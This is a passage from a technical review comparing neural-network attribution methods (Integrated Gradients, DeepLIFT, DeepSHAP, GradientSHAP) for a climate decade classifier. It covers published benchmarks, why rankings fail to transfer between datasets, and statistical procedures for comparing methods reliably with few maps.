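None of these explanations is established, and other results are evidence against a general weakness in DeepSHAP. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that their finding contradicts earlier ones. DeepSHAP tied with Integrated Gradients on circles and squares, so max-pooling does not always disadvantage it. The two methods also produced almost identical maps for the network that estimates global temperature. DeepSHAP performed better on Katakam's synthetic tables, though its larger background set may have helped.

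The convolutional result is therefore a reason to test DeepSHAP carefully before using it on a similar network, but it doesn't rule the method out. A quick first step would be to repeat the comparison on logits and report DeepSHAP's completeness error.

### Why LRP-z won, and by how much

For the fully connected network, Bommer and colleagues wanted a method that was robust and faithful, gave concentrated maps and responded to changes in the weights. They chose LRP-z, which is not one of the four methods compared here. They also call input times gradient and Integrated Gradients suitable, and recommend adding a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad because it may show other aspects of the decision.

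The first version of the study shows how narrow the choice was. In it, Bommer and colleagues ranked the methods from 1 (best) downwards and gave methods the same rank if their scores differed by no more than the standard error. This version scaled the scores differently, used a smaller North Atlantic region and did not include DeepSHAP, so its numbers can't be combined with the later skill scores. Each cell gives the rank on the fully connected network, then on the convolutional one:

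| Property | Integrated Gradients | LRP-z | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Faithfulness | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Parameter randomisation | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Concentration | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Location | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |

On the fully connected network, LRP-z scored higher than Integrated Gradients only on concentration (0.968 ± 0.004 against 0.950 ± 0.003). On the convolutional network, the two tied on everything except location, where Integrated Gradients did better. In the final version, Integrated Gradients also scored higher on ROAD than input times gradient for the fully connected network, where input times gradient is equivalent to LRP-z. A researcher who cared more about faithfulness than concentration could therefore have chosen Integrated Gradients from the same results.

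The methods' robustness scores are also much further apart in the first version than in the final one. In the first, scores on the local Lipschitz estimate ranged from about 0.06 for FusionGrad and NoiseGrad to 0.88 for positive-only LRP, with Integrated Gradients at 0.58. In the final version, every method scored between 0.85 and 0.93. The scale and some settings, such as SmoothGrad's noise level, changed between the versions, so the wide spread in the first is not good evidence that the methods differ greatly in stability.

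Choosing LRP-z over Integrated Gradients can change what a scientist concludes about the climate. The first version compares the two methods on the map for 2068. LRP-z gives the North Atlantic patch mostly positive attributions. Integrated Gradients gives it some weak positive attributions and stronger negative ones, and the patch stands out no more than Australia. The network's biases could explain this difference, as well as the disagreement between DeepSHAP and LRP-z in the final version.

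From the LRP-z map, Bommer and colleagues conclude that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic and its cooling patch. They may be right, but the sign of the patch's contribution is still in doubt for a comparison of 2068 with the long-term average. Integrated Gradients suits that comparison better, and replacing the patch's temperatures with their averages would directly check the sign.

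### Other studies of the same task

In *Localizing regional signals of climate variability using integrated gradients*, Gamido and Paraan (2024) also worked with a convolutional network that assigns maps of surface air temperature to decades. They benchmarked several attribution algorithms, found that Integrated Gradients performed best, and used it to make composite maps for different periods. The regions it highlighted were similar to those in earlier work that used another algorithm.

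This adds some support for Integrated Gradients on the convolutional version of the task. The agreement about regions is weaker evidence than the benchmark, because two methods can highlight the same areas and still disagree about which of those areas favoured the predicted decade. Two networks trained on similar warming patterns could also rely on the same misleading feature.

GradientSHAP appears only in the tutorial *Quantus x Climate*. The tutorial's abstract lists it with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP-z and occlusion, which covers part of the map and records the change in output. The tutorial's slides list six methods, leaving out GradientSHAP and adding SmoothGrad, input times gradient and Grad-CAM, which uses a network's convolutional layers to highlight regions. The slides explain how to score and rank methods but give no results, so the tutorial is not evidence for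 or against GradientSHAP.

Bommer and colleagues compare only one of the six possible pairs among the four methods, Integrated Gradients with DeepSHAP. If their DeepSHAP was really DeepLIFT, they compared Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT and did not score DeepSHAP with a background set of real maps. Neither their study nor the tutorial includes a score for GradientSHAP or a test of DeepLIFT under its own name.

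Researchers could fill these gaps without running a climate model, because Bommer and colleagues have published their preprocessed data and code. A useful comparison would apply all four methods to the same logits of the same trained networks. It would use an all-zero reference for both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and the same set of real background maps for both DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. Also averaging Integrated Gradients over those background maps would show whether any remaining difference comes from the method or from the references.

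## Why rankings from other datasets do not transfer

The method that wins on one dataset often doesn't win on others, even among methods as closely related as DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. A published benchmark, even one with thousands of examples, is therefore an unreliable substitute for running that comparison.

### Eight image datasets

Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 attribution methods to eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. The methods included Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, DeepSHAP and expected gradients, which is GradientSHAP without the added noise. The network depended on the size of the images:

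| Datasets | Image size | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) | 28 × 28, grey | Two convolutional layers and a hidden dense layer |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers) | 32 × 32, colour | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 (photographs) | 224 × 224, colour | ResNet18 |

The ResNets are deeper and have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer. Gevaert and colleagues explained the logits and scored the attributions with 13 metrics, most of them faithfulness tests such as deletion, insertion, IROF and Infidelity.

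They then compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT image by image on three of the datasets. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80% of the images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10, the difference was much smaller. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images for almost every metric. A user who picked DeepSHAP for its ImageNet results and applied it to MNIST would have run many extra passes and got worse scores on most images.

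The ImageNet result is also of little help in choosing a method to explain one particular map. DeepSHAP lost on 20 to 40% of the images, and the two methods' overall scores were very similar, so many of DeepSHAP's wins must have been narrow.

DeepSHAP is DeepLIFT averaged over several references, so the reversal depends on whether averaging helps. MNIST digits sit on a plain background, so a single blank image may already represent "no digit" well, and averaging over other digits would then mostly add irrelevant strokes. Photographs have no equivalent blank image. This explanation is a guess, and Gevaert and colleagues do not say which reference they used for DeepLIFT.

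DeepLIFT's ranking on MNIST may not transfer to the convolutional decade classifier, even though the MNIST network is the most similar of the three. The tasks differ in at least two ways that could matter as much as that similarity. Unlike MNIST images, temperature maps have no blank background, and the decade classifier has about 4,100 maps, compared with MNIST's 60,000 training images.

### Metrics that disagree

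Which method ranks first also depends on the metric. Gevaert and colleagues compared pairs of metrics across images and found that most rank correlations were relatively low. DeepLIFT may therefore score well on an image by one metric and badly on the same image by another.

Different versions of the same metric agreed better. On ImageNet, correlations between versions that replaced masked pixels with different values ranged from 0.54 (insertion, constant and random values) to 0.92 (IROF, constant and blurred values). Scores from removing the most relevant pixels first had strongly negative correlations with scores from removing the least relevant first, which count as agreement because the two scores run in opposite directions. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that one of the two orders is enough. But Rong and colleagues compared how the two orders rank methods, which matters for choosing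 one, and found almost no agreement with constant replacement values.

Other results from the same benchmark show that metrics can favour different methods. On the CIFAR datasets and the large photographs, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP beat DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients on some metrics and lost to them on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this is because Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP produce coarse maps, while the other three produce fine-grained ones. In a worked example on ImageNet, Grad-CAM outscored DeepSHAP on most of the metrics they selected, but lost clearly on IROF and on a test that counts how many pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes.

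Even a single metric often ranked the methods differently from one image to the next. Gevaert and colleagues measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. The values were mostly low, though higher for MNIST and FashionMNIST than for the other datasets. A metric that ranks methods consistently on images of digits may therefore not do so on temperature maps.

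### Text, photographs and sleep recordings

More recent comparisons also contradict one another. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on a language model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency (a focus on pursuing goals). They used 4,735 short texts from four sources: tweets about Covid-19, film reviews, stories about verbal aggression and very short tweets. One test removed the words with the largest attributions, the other kept only those words, and both measured how much the model's output changed. Integrated Gradients did better than DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on both tests for all four sources.

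However, Aghababaei and colleagues tuned only Integrated Gradients. They tried four references and five step counts, and settled on an all-zero reference with 300 steps. They ran DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP with the Captum library's default settings. Captum's GradientSHAP takes five draws by default, which leaves a lot of sampling error. The running times are consistent with so few draws, since GradientSHAP took 0.047 seconds per text, compared with 0.046 for DeepLIFT and 0.454 for Integrated Gradients.

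*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reaches the opposite order for photographs. It introduces a new family of attribution methods and compares them with existing ones, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, classified the photographs:

| Test | VGG-16: Integrated Gradients | VGG-16: DeepLIFT | ResNet-50: Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50: DeepLIFT |
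|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit over the first 5% of removals (lower is better) | 15.39 | 13.05 | 6.28 | 5.97 |
| Average logit over the first 20% of removals (lower is better) | 11.89 | 9.32 | 5.82 | 5.29 |
| Average logit while removing square patches (lower is better) | 6.44 | 6.05 | 4.95 | 4.52 |
| Share of attribution inside the object (higher is better) | 0.550 | 0.542 | 0.507 | 0.543 |
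| Highest point inside the object (higher is better) | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.604 | 0.727 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.27 |

DeepLIFT was more faithful on both networks, and on ResNet-50 the 95% confidence intervals for the three faithfulness tests don't overlap. Integrated Gradients was slightly more robust, but the robustness intervals overlap. For location, Integrated Gradients led on VGG-16 and DeepLIFT on ResNet-50.

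The third comparison measures agreement between methods instead of their quality. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) used DeepLIFT to explain a convolutional network that finds brief awakenings in overnight recordings of breathing, pulse, muscle activity and other signals. For one randomly selected awakening, they also ran GradientSHAP with the same reference they used for DeepLIFT, random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

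When Kraft and colleagues ranked the channels by their total positive attribution over time, the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. But within most channels, the two methods' attributions over time correlated weakly. Only the channel that records abdominal movement during breathing reached a moderate correlation.

Two methods can easily agree on totals while disagreeing on details. If one method gives a channel attributions of 1, 0 and 3 at three moments and another gives it 3, 1 and 0, both totals are 4, but the correlation over time is −0.5. Two methods could likewise agree that the North Atlantic matters more than Southeast Asia and still highlight different parts of the North Atlantic. A correlation of 0.93 therefore supports using either method to rank channels for this one awakening, but not to find the decisive moment. It also doesn't show that either ranking is correct.

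### What could reverse the order

The text and photograph studies differ in data, networks, metrics and settings, so comparing them cannot show why DeepLIFT lost one and won the other. Some results within each study are more informative.

*Playing the Network Backward* uses the same photographs and tests for both networks, so the reversal in the location rankings must come almost entirely from the network, although Integrated Gradients also used 20 steps on VGG-16 and 50 on ResNet-50. Depth may not be the cause, since ResNet-50 also has shortcuts and was trained differently. In the benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues, DeepSHAP had a clear lead only on ImageNet, which depth alone can't explain because the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks have similar depths, at 18 and 20 layers.

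Attention may explain DeepLIFT's poor result on text. The language model is a transformer, whose attention layers multiply units together, and DeepLIFT's completeness guarantee doesn't cover such products. Sarpong and Commey list attention, group normalisation, addition and concatenation as operations that break the close relationship between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Addition and concatenation are linear, so they should cause trouble only if the software mishandles them, but attention is a real problem. *Playing the Network Backward* applies DeepLIFT to its convolutional networks but not to its transformer. Aghababaei and colleagues could have tested this explanation by measuring DeepLIFT's completeness error, but they report that error only for Integrated Gradients.

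The data can change the results even when the network design stays fixed, probably because the network learns a different function. Gevaert and colleagues used the same network design for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which all have the same image size. DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients beat random attributions on every metric on SVHN, but did well on only some metrics on the two CIFAR datasets.

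Correlation between inputs could affect the rankings, but none of these studies varied it. Krell and colleagues varied it but tested none of the four methods compared here, so we don't know how it affects the ranking of those methods.

**The reference.** In *Playing the Network Backward*, Integrated Gradients uses a black image as its reference, while the faithfulness tests replace removed pixels with the image's mean. Such a mismatch can cost a method its lead. Take a linear score 3x₁ + x₂ for two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.9, where black is 0 and the mean is 0.5:

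| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution relative to black | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Attribution relative to the mean | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Drop when the mean replaces the pixel | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With the black reference, Integrated Gradients ranks the first pixel higher and scores worse on the test. DeepLIFT with the mean as its reference would rank the second pixel higher and pass. The two methods give identical results on a linear score if they share a reference. The paper doesn't state DeepLIFT's reference. If it was Captum's default of all zeros, which is roughly the average colour for normalised photographs, some of DeepLIFT's lead may come from how well that reference matches the test. Rerunning Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT's reference would show whether it does.

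Methods that share a reference can still produce different attributions, as they did on the sleep recordings. The weak correlations there could reflect a real difference between DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, or just GradientSHAP's sampling error. Running GradientSHAP twice with different random draws would show how much its attributions vary from sampling alone.

The choice of metric is the easiest cause to isolate, because you can score the same attribution maps with every metric. On VGG-16, for example, Grad-CAM placed 82% of its 1,000 highest-scoring points inside the object, and DeepLIFT placed 65%. But over the first 20% of pixel removals, the average logit was 12.5 for Grad-CAM and 9.3 for DeepLIFT. The lower logit means DeepLIFT was better at finding the pixels that support the prediction.

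All three recent comparisons also discard information about signs. The text and photograph tests rank attributions by absolute value, and the sleep study adds up only the positive ones. Their results are therefore weak evidence about which method gets the sign of the North Atlantic patch right.

On text, the settings for Integrated Gradients made little difference to faithfulness. Three of the four references performed about equally well, and scores hardly changed beyond 50 steps. Aghababaei and colleagues would probably still have ranked Integrated Gradients first with less tuning. But GradientSHAP could have gained a lot from more draws, so their comparison can't show whether GradientSHAP's result reflects the method or its default settings.

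The choice of background set raises the same problem for DeepSHAP. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, used 40 random training samples as its background set and warns that the results may depend on which samples the set contains. A benchmark score for DeepSHAP therefore depends partly on a background set that a climate scientist can't reuse.

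### What does carry over

Properties that follow from a method's definition hold on any dataset if the network meets their conditions, which a user can check before training. These properties include DeepLIFT's exact completeness, Integrated Gradients' implementation invariance, and the zero attribution that all four methods give to an input equal to every reference (apart from the effect of GradientSHAP's noise).

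The number of passes a method needs also transfers from one dataset to another, but its running time does not. With 300 steps, Integrated Gradients needs over a hundred times as many passes as DeepLIFT, yet it took only ten times as long on the texts, presumably because the graphics processor evaluated many steps at once.

A benchmark can also refute a general claim. The MNIST result shows that DeepSHAP does not always improve on DeepLIFT, so a user with a new dataset should test whether the extra references help. Based on their results from eight datasets, Gevaert and colleagues also advise users to measure the methods on their own task instead of relying on results from standard datasets.

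## Measuring differences reliably with few maps

Gevaert and colleagues advise testing the methods on one's own data, which avoids relying on a ranking from photographs, but a small dataset causes other errors. Some make a difference between two methods look more certain than it is, and others create an apparent difference where none exists. Most have recognisable signs, and the remedies are practical for a network as small as the decade classifier.

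### Maps from the same run

The usual standard error of an average score is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of maps. This formula assumes that the maps are independent, but maps from one ensemble member share slow swings in ocean temperature, so a method that scores unusually well on a member's map for 2040 may also do so on its map for 2043.

Suppose a user scores 50 maps from the eight test members, and the scores of any two maps from the same member have a correlation of ρ = 0.3. With an average of m = 6.25 maps per member, the effective number of maps is

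n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 50 / (1 + 5.25 × 0.3) ≈ 19.

The usual standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √(50/19) ≈ 1.6. A test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate would actually have a rate of about 22%.

Scoring more maps from the same members hardly helps. At the same correlation, all 1,288 test maps are equivalent to only about 26 independent ones. Taking one map per decade from each member gives 136 maps, equivalent to about 23 independent ones. This smaller set takes a tenth of the work and gives every decade equal weight.

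If the maps from each member are dependent, the members' average scores will vary more than they would with independent maps. If single-map scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, averages of about six independent maps should have a standard deviation of about 0.04. With a correlation of 0.3 between maps, it would be about 0.064.

The remedy is to treat each member as one data point. The user averages the differences between the two methods within each of the eight members. The 95% confidence interval is the mean of these eight averages ± 2.36 · s/√8, where s is their standard deviation. This is simpler and safer than resampling whole members, in which the user draws eight members at random with replacement, keeps all the maps from each, and recomputes the average difference. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, but with only eight members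 it is over a fifth too narrow.

Bommer and colleagues divided by √50 to get their standard errors, but they drew their 50 maps from all 40 members, so few maps shared a member. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors would be only about 1.2 times too small.

Studies of brain recordings have the same problem, with people in place of ensemble members. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* uses data from 140 people, with each recording divided into about 200 overlapping two-second segments. The study keeps all of a person's segments on the same side of every data split, and it averages attributions within each person before combining people. According to the paper, splitting by segment can inflate accuracy.

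### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Two networks trained on the same maps from different random starting weights can be equally accurate and still give different attribution maps. These differences become visible only when somebody retrains the network. Recent studies suggest they can be large.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds and ranked the features by their SHAP values on a fixed test set. The order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across models. For the worst pair, the order flipped about half the time, so a single model's ranking of those two features was no better than chance. The unstable share rose to 37% when each seed also had its own train-test split. The paper attributes the increase to the changing test sets, but the training data also changed, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

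*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares two sources of randomness in the importance scores of networks trained on data from four online courses. The scores varied widely across five networks with different seeds, but much less across five runs of the explanation method on one network, and for two of the courses those runs hardly differed. A user with limited computing time should therefore probably train more networks before adding runs of the explanation method.

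Models that agree on predictions don't necessarily agree on explanations either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that predicted the same classes, using 24 datasets. The two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. Matching only the predicted class is also a weak condition, because two networks can both choose the 2060s with very different logits, and their attributions then have to differ.

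Thackshanaramana also proves that more data cannot remove the gap between model types that cannot represent the same functions, such as a linear model and a decision tree when features interact. The proof does not apply to two decade classifiers of the same design, because they can represent the same functions. Krell and colleagues found that differences between retrained networks nearly vanished with a million training maps, though nobody will have that many real maps.

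These studies measure how much attributions change, but a user choosing a method needs to know whether retraining changes which method scores best. Katakam provides some evidence by repeating the invented-table experiments with four seeds, each with new data and a new network. On the task with products of columns, DeepSHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients in rank correlation was 0.034, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.004 for either method, so the order was stable. On the linear task, the lead was 0.083, but the standard deviations were 0.047 and 0.061. Katakam does not report the difference for each seed, so we can't tell whether DeepSHAP scored higher every time on that task.

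The error bars in Bommer and colleagues' comparison leave this variation out, because they reflect only the spread across maps. If the difference between two methods varies from network to network with standard deviation σ_N, and from member to member with standard deviation σ_M, the standard error of its average is roughly

√(σ_N²/K + σ_M²/M),

for K networks and M members. With σ_N = 0.03, σ_M = 0.02 and eight members, one network gives a standard error of 0.031 and ten networks give 0.012. With one network the standard error can never fall below 0.03, however many maps the user scores.

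Whether to count this variation depends on the purpose. Someone explaining one particular network needs only the best method for that network, but a climate scientist studying the warming pattern needs conclusions that still hold after the network is retrained.

Everything except the seed should stay fixed when measuring the variation. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) does this well by explaining every trained model on the same 200 held-out patients, with the same method, background set and preprocessing. However, it chose patients with predicted probabilities close to 50%, and explanations of such borderline cases may vary more than most. Fixing the order of the training data does not remove all the randomness. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) uses all its data in every training step, so it has no random batches, but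 its runs still differ because of the starting weights and dropout (switching off random units during training).

The user can average the attribution map itself over ten networks. With Integrated Gradients, the result is exactly the attribution map of the ten networks' average logit. The average should come with a map of how many networks agree on the sign at each point. If the signs were random, nine or more of the ten networks would still agree at about 2% of points, or nearly 300 points on this grid. With 96 blocks instead of single points, they would agree by chance in only about two blocks.

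Blocks also reduce the disagreement itself, as the sea temperature benchmark showed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) offers similar evidence for photographs. It compares models through correlations between their scores for whole image regions. Most of these correlations stayed highly stable when the models were retrained with other seeds, although attribution maps are known to vary.

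### A faithful map of an overfitted network

A network that has memorised its training maps uses details unrelated to the decade. A correct attribution map will show those details, usually as speckle, which a user may mistake for a fault in the method. A method that smooths the speckle away will look better but describe the network less accurately.

A large gap between training and test accuracy is a sign of memorisation. Katakam's networks memorised the training labels on the two harder tasks and got only 84 to 85% of the test labels right. Their confidence didn't reveal the problem, since their wrong answers had an average predicted probability of about 0.94.

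Validation can miss the problem if the validation maps come from the same runs as the training maps. Bommer and colleagues set whole members aside for testing, but they describe splitting the temperature maps from the other 32 members into training and validation sets. If they drew the validation maps at random, a run's map for 2031 could be in the validation set while its maps for 2030 and 2032 were in the training set. A network that had memorised that run's ocean temperatures would then do well on validation too.

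The remedy is to validate on whole members, stop training when their error stops falling, and penalise large weights. The user should compare methods only after the gap between training and validation error has closed. If a gap remains, it helps to compute attributions for the same years in training and held-out members. Block totals that are consistently larger in the training members suggest memorised detail.

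### Small background sets

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP compare a map with a random sample of reference maps, so a different sample gives different attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore treats an attribution as one draw of a random variable, even when the network and the input are fixed.

This error is easy to calculate for a linear logit. If the slope at a grid point is 2 and the temperature there has a standard deviation of 1, the attribution is 2 × (x − the background average), and its standard error is 2/√R for R background maps. That is 0.63 for ten maps, 0.32 for 40 and 0.20 for 100. A point 0.1 standard deviations warmer than average should get an attribution of 0.2. With 40 background maps, the number used in the brain-recording study, about a quarter of the draws would give its attribution the wrong sign.

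This noise is hard to spot on a map. The background average still contains some weather, which covers whole regions, so the error is a smooth patch that a climate scientist could easily mistake for a real pattern.

A patch that moves or disappears with a new background set is a reliable sign of noise from the choice of background maps, and five sets are enough to see it. Drawing the same number of maps from each decade reduces this noise, because the set can no longer contain too many late, warm years by chance. If the trend accounts for 60% of the temperature variance at a point, the standard error with 40 maps falls from 0.32 to about 0.20. The background maps should also come from as many training members as possible, for the same reason that test maps should.

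When comparing DeepSHAP with GradientSHAP, the user should give both the same background maps, so that much of this error cancels in the difference. GradientSHAP also has its own sampling error, so it needs enough draws. The user should check that other sampling methods have enough samples too. Krell and colleagues, using maps of only 460 points, found that Kernel SHAP gave different attributions on repeated runs with 1,000 or 5,000 evaluations of the network and became stable at 10,000.

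### Which maps to score

Many studies explain only correct predictions. That makes sense when the score depends on a known answer, but less so for the decade classifier, where the aim is to find the method that best describes the network. A faithful method should also explain mistakes, and a user looking for faults in the network needs those explanations most. The network can also predict the correct decade for unsound reasons. In Higgs and colleagues' experiment, the attributions were furthest from the physics where the forecasts were best.

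The definition of "correct" also affects which maps are selected. A network that gives all its probability to the 2060s produces an estimate of 2065, so a map from 2060 fails Bommer and colleagues' two-year criterion even though the network predicts the right decade. To pass, the network has to divide its probability between the 2050s and the 2060s. The criterion therefore selects confident predictions from the middle of a decade and divided ones from its edges. In tests such as ROAD, which count changes in the predicted decade, the divided predictions will change after very little masking.

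Scoring only correctly classified maps is at least fair to the methods if they all explain the same maps and the same network. It is less fair when comparing two networks, because each has its own set of correctly classified maps. In that case, the user can score only the maps that both networks got right. It is generally better to score a random sample of all held-out maps and report results for the correctly and incorrectly classified ones separately. If the methods rank differently in the two groups, the ranking would have depended on the filter.

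Bommer and colleagues took maps from both the training and test data because the number of correct predictions varied from year to year, and they wanted some for every year. If each test map has a 30% chance of passing the two-year criterion, the chance that all eight test maps for a given year fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so about nine of the 161 years would have no correct test map.

The network may have memorised its training maps, so scores on them may not carry over to new weather. Training maps and unseen maps would then score differently, and a combined average would hide the difference. Krell and colleagues explained 100 training maps and 100 validation maps for each network and got very similar results, with slightly higher agreement on the training maps. Their networks learned a different kind of task, so the decade classifier still needs its own check.

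Cross-validation by member removes the shortage of test maps. The user divides the 40 members into five groups of eight and trains five networks, each without one of the groups. All 6,440 maps can then be used for testing, each with the network that wasn't trained on it. The brain-recording study does this with five groups of people. The drawback is that the eight members in a group share a network, so an odd network affects the results for all of them. Training ten networks per group and averaging their scores reduces this problem. This takes 50 networks, the same number that Bommer and colleagues trained of each kind.

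### A paired comparison

Some maps are easy for every method and others are hard. If two methods explain the same maps, the user can subtract their scores map by map, which removes most of that variation. Gevaert and colleagues recommend this design with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not require the scores to follow a normal distribution. It has four steps:

1. Subtract one method's score from the other's for each map.
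2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and, separately, those of the negative ones.
4. Find how often random signs would give a smaller sum at least as low as the one observed. This is the p-value.

The table gives invented faithfulness correlations for ten held-out maps, and higher is better. Each map comes from a different member and a different year, so the pairs are close to independent.

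| Map | Integrated Gradients | DeepSHAP | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.46 | +0.06 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.45 | +0.03 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 | +0.08 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.43 | +0.01 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.47 | +0.11 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.43 | +0.07 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | +0.09 | 9 |

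The negative ranks add up to 2 + 4 = 6 and the positive ones to 49. Ten differences can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs, and in 14 of them the negative ranks add up to 6 or less. Another 14 patterns are equally extreme in the other direction, so p = 28/1,024 ≈ 0.027.

Pairing roughly halves the standard error of the difference between the methods. Their averages are 0.506 and 0.462, with standard errors of 0.029 and 0.015. If we treat them as unrelated samples, the difference is 0.044 ± 0.032, which is weak evidence that the methods differ. The paired differences have the same average, but their standard error is only 0.015. Charts that give each method its own error bar, as Bommer and colleagues' do, can therefore make a consistent difference look doubtful.

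A p-value does not measure how large or how common an advantage is. Gevaert and colleagues measure how common it is with the common-language effect size, the share of inputs on which one method beats the other. Here it is 8/10 = 0.8, but with only ten maps the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. The median difference, 0.055, should be reported with it, because a method could win on 80% of maps by a margin too small to matter. With many maps, even trivial margins become statistically significant. Gevaert and colleagues scored 256 images per dataset, enough for a small advantage to pass their threshold of p < 0.01.

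If each member supplies several maps, the user should average the differences within each member and then rank the averages. Otherwise the test treats dependent maps as independent, and the p-value will be too small.

Testing several properties needs a further correction, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Suppose the same ten maps give p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.027, 0.23 and 0.63 on five metrics. The first becomes 0.02 and is significant. The second becomes 0.056, so neither it nor the remaining three, including the 0.027 from the table, are significant.

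It therefore helps to test few metrics. In their worked example on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues first ran every metric on 64 images. They dropped those that ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image (a Krippendorff's α below 0.3), and then those that nearly duplicated another metric. A pilot like this for the decade classifier should use different maps from the final test.

### Choosing on some members and confirming on others

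Even a careful test is misleading if the user scores many candidates and reports only the winner. Suppose several methods are equally good, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. Chance alone will spread them out:

| Number of candidates | Average gap between best and worst | Average overstatement of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
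| 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Even if the four methods compared here were equally good, their scores would differ by 0.06 on average from best to worst, and one method would seem to have won. This gap grows with the number of candidates. Bommer and colleagues compared nine methods on the fully connected network. Settings count as candidates too, so trying four references with five step counts each makes 20 candidates. Scoring all the candidates on the same maps reduces the gap, because they then share part of their errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the figures in the table are halved.

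A method that won by chance will lose some or all of its lead on new maps. To check for this, the user can pick the method on some ensemble members and compare it with the runner-up on others. The new maps must come from different members because other years of the same runs would share some of the chance effects that favoured the winner. The user should report the score from the second set of members, because the score from the first is biased upwards.

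Eight test members are barely enough to choose a method and confirm the choice. With four members for choosing and four for confirming, a two-sided signed-rank test on the member averages cannot give a p-value below 2/16 = 0.125. Choosing on three and confirming on five works slightly better. A one-sided test is then fair because the first three members determine which method is predicted to win, and five wins out of five give p = 1/32 ≈ 0.03. But a method that wins on 80% of members in general would win on all five only about a third of the time.

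Cross-validation by member makes it practical to confirm the choice of method, since the user can choose on 20 members and confirm on the other 20. In a test that counts only wins and losses, the chosen method would need to beat the other on at least 15 of the 20 confirmation members. A method that truly wins on 80% of members would pass about four times in five. If the chosen method doesn't pass, the user should treat the two as tied on that metric.

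## Choosing a method and reporting the choice

Held-out ensemble members can confirm that one method outscores another, but not that the scores measure what the scientist needs. The order of decisions matters for this, because somebody who sees the scores first can easily find a question that suits the winner. A sensible order is:

1. State the scientific question, such as "Which temperature changes since 1920–1949 led the network to prefer the 2060s to the 1930s for this map?"
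2. Fix the output and the reference that fit the question, and use them for every method.
3. Drop any method that fails the completeness check, or whose maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.
4. Score the remaining methods on the properties the question needs, and no others.
5. Compare the methods in pairs on the same maps.
6. Confirm the winner on ensemble members that played no part in the choice.

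Fixing the reference makes the method much easier to choose. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over a background set, and GradientSHAP estimates the same average for Integrated Gradients, so the user can decide from the scientific question whether to use one reference or many. The user needs tests only to choose between Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input, and DeepLIFT, which uses multipliers computed layer by layer.

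A completeness check can fail because of software errors or too few draws, so the user should rule these out before rejecting a method. For the randomisation check, a reasonable rule is to reject a method if randomising the classifier's weights changes its signed map no more than adding a little noise to the input does.

### Two published procedures

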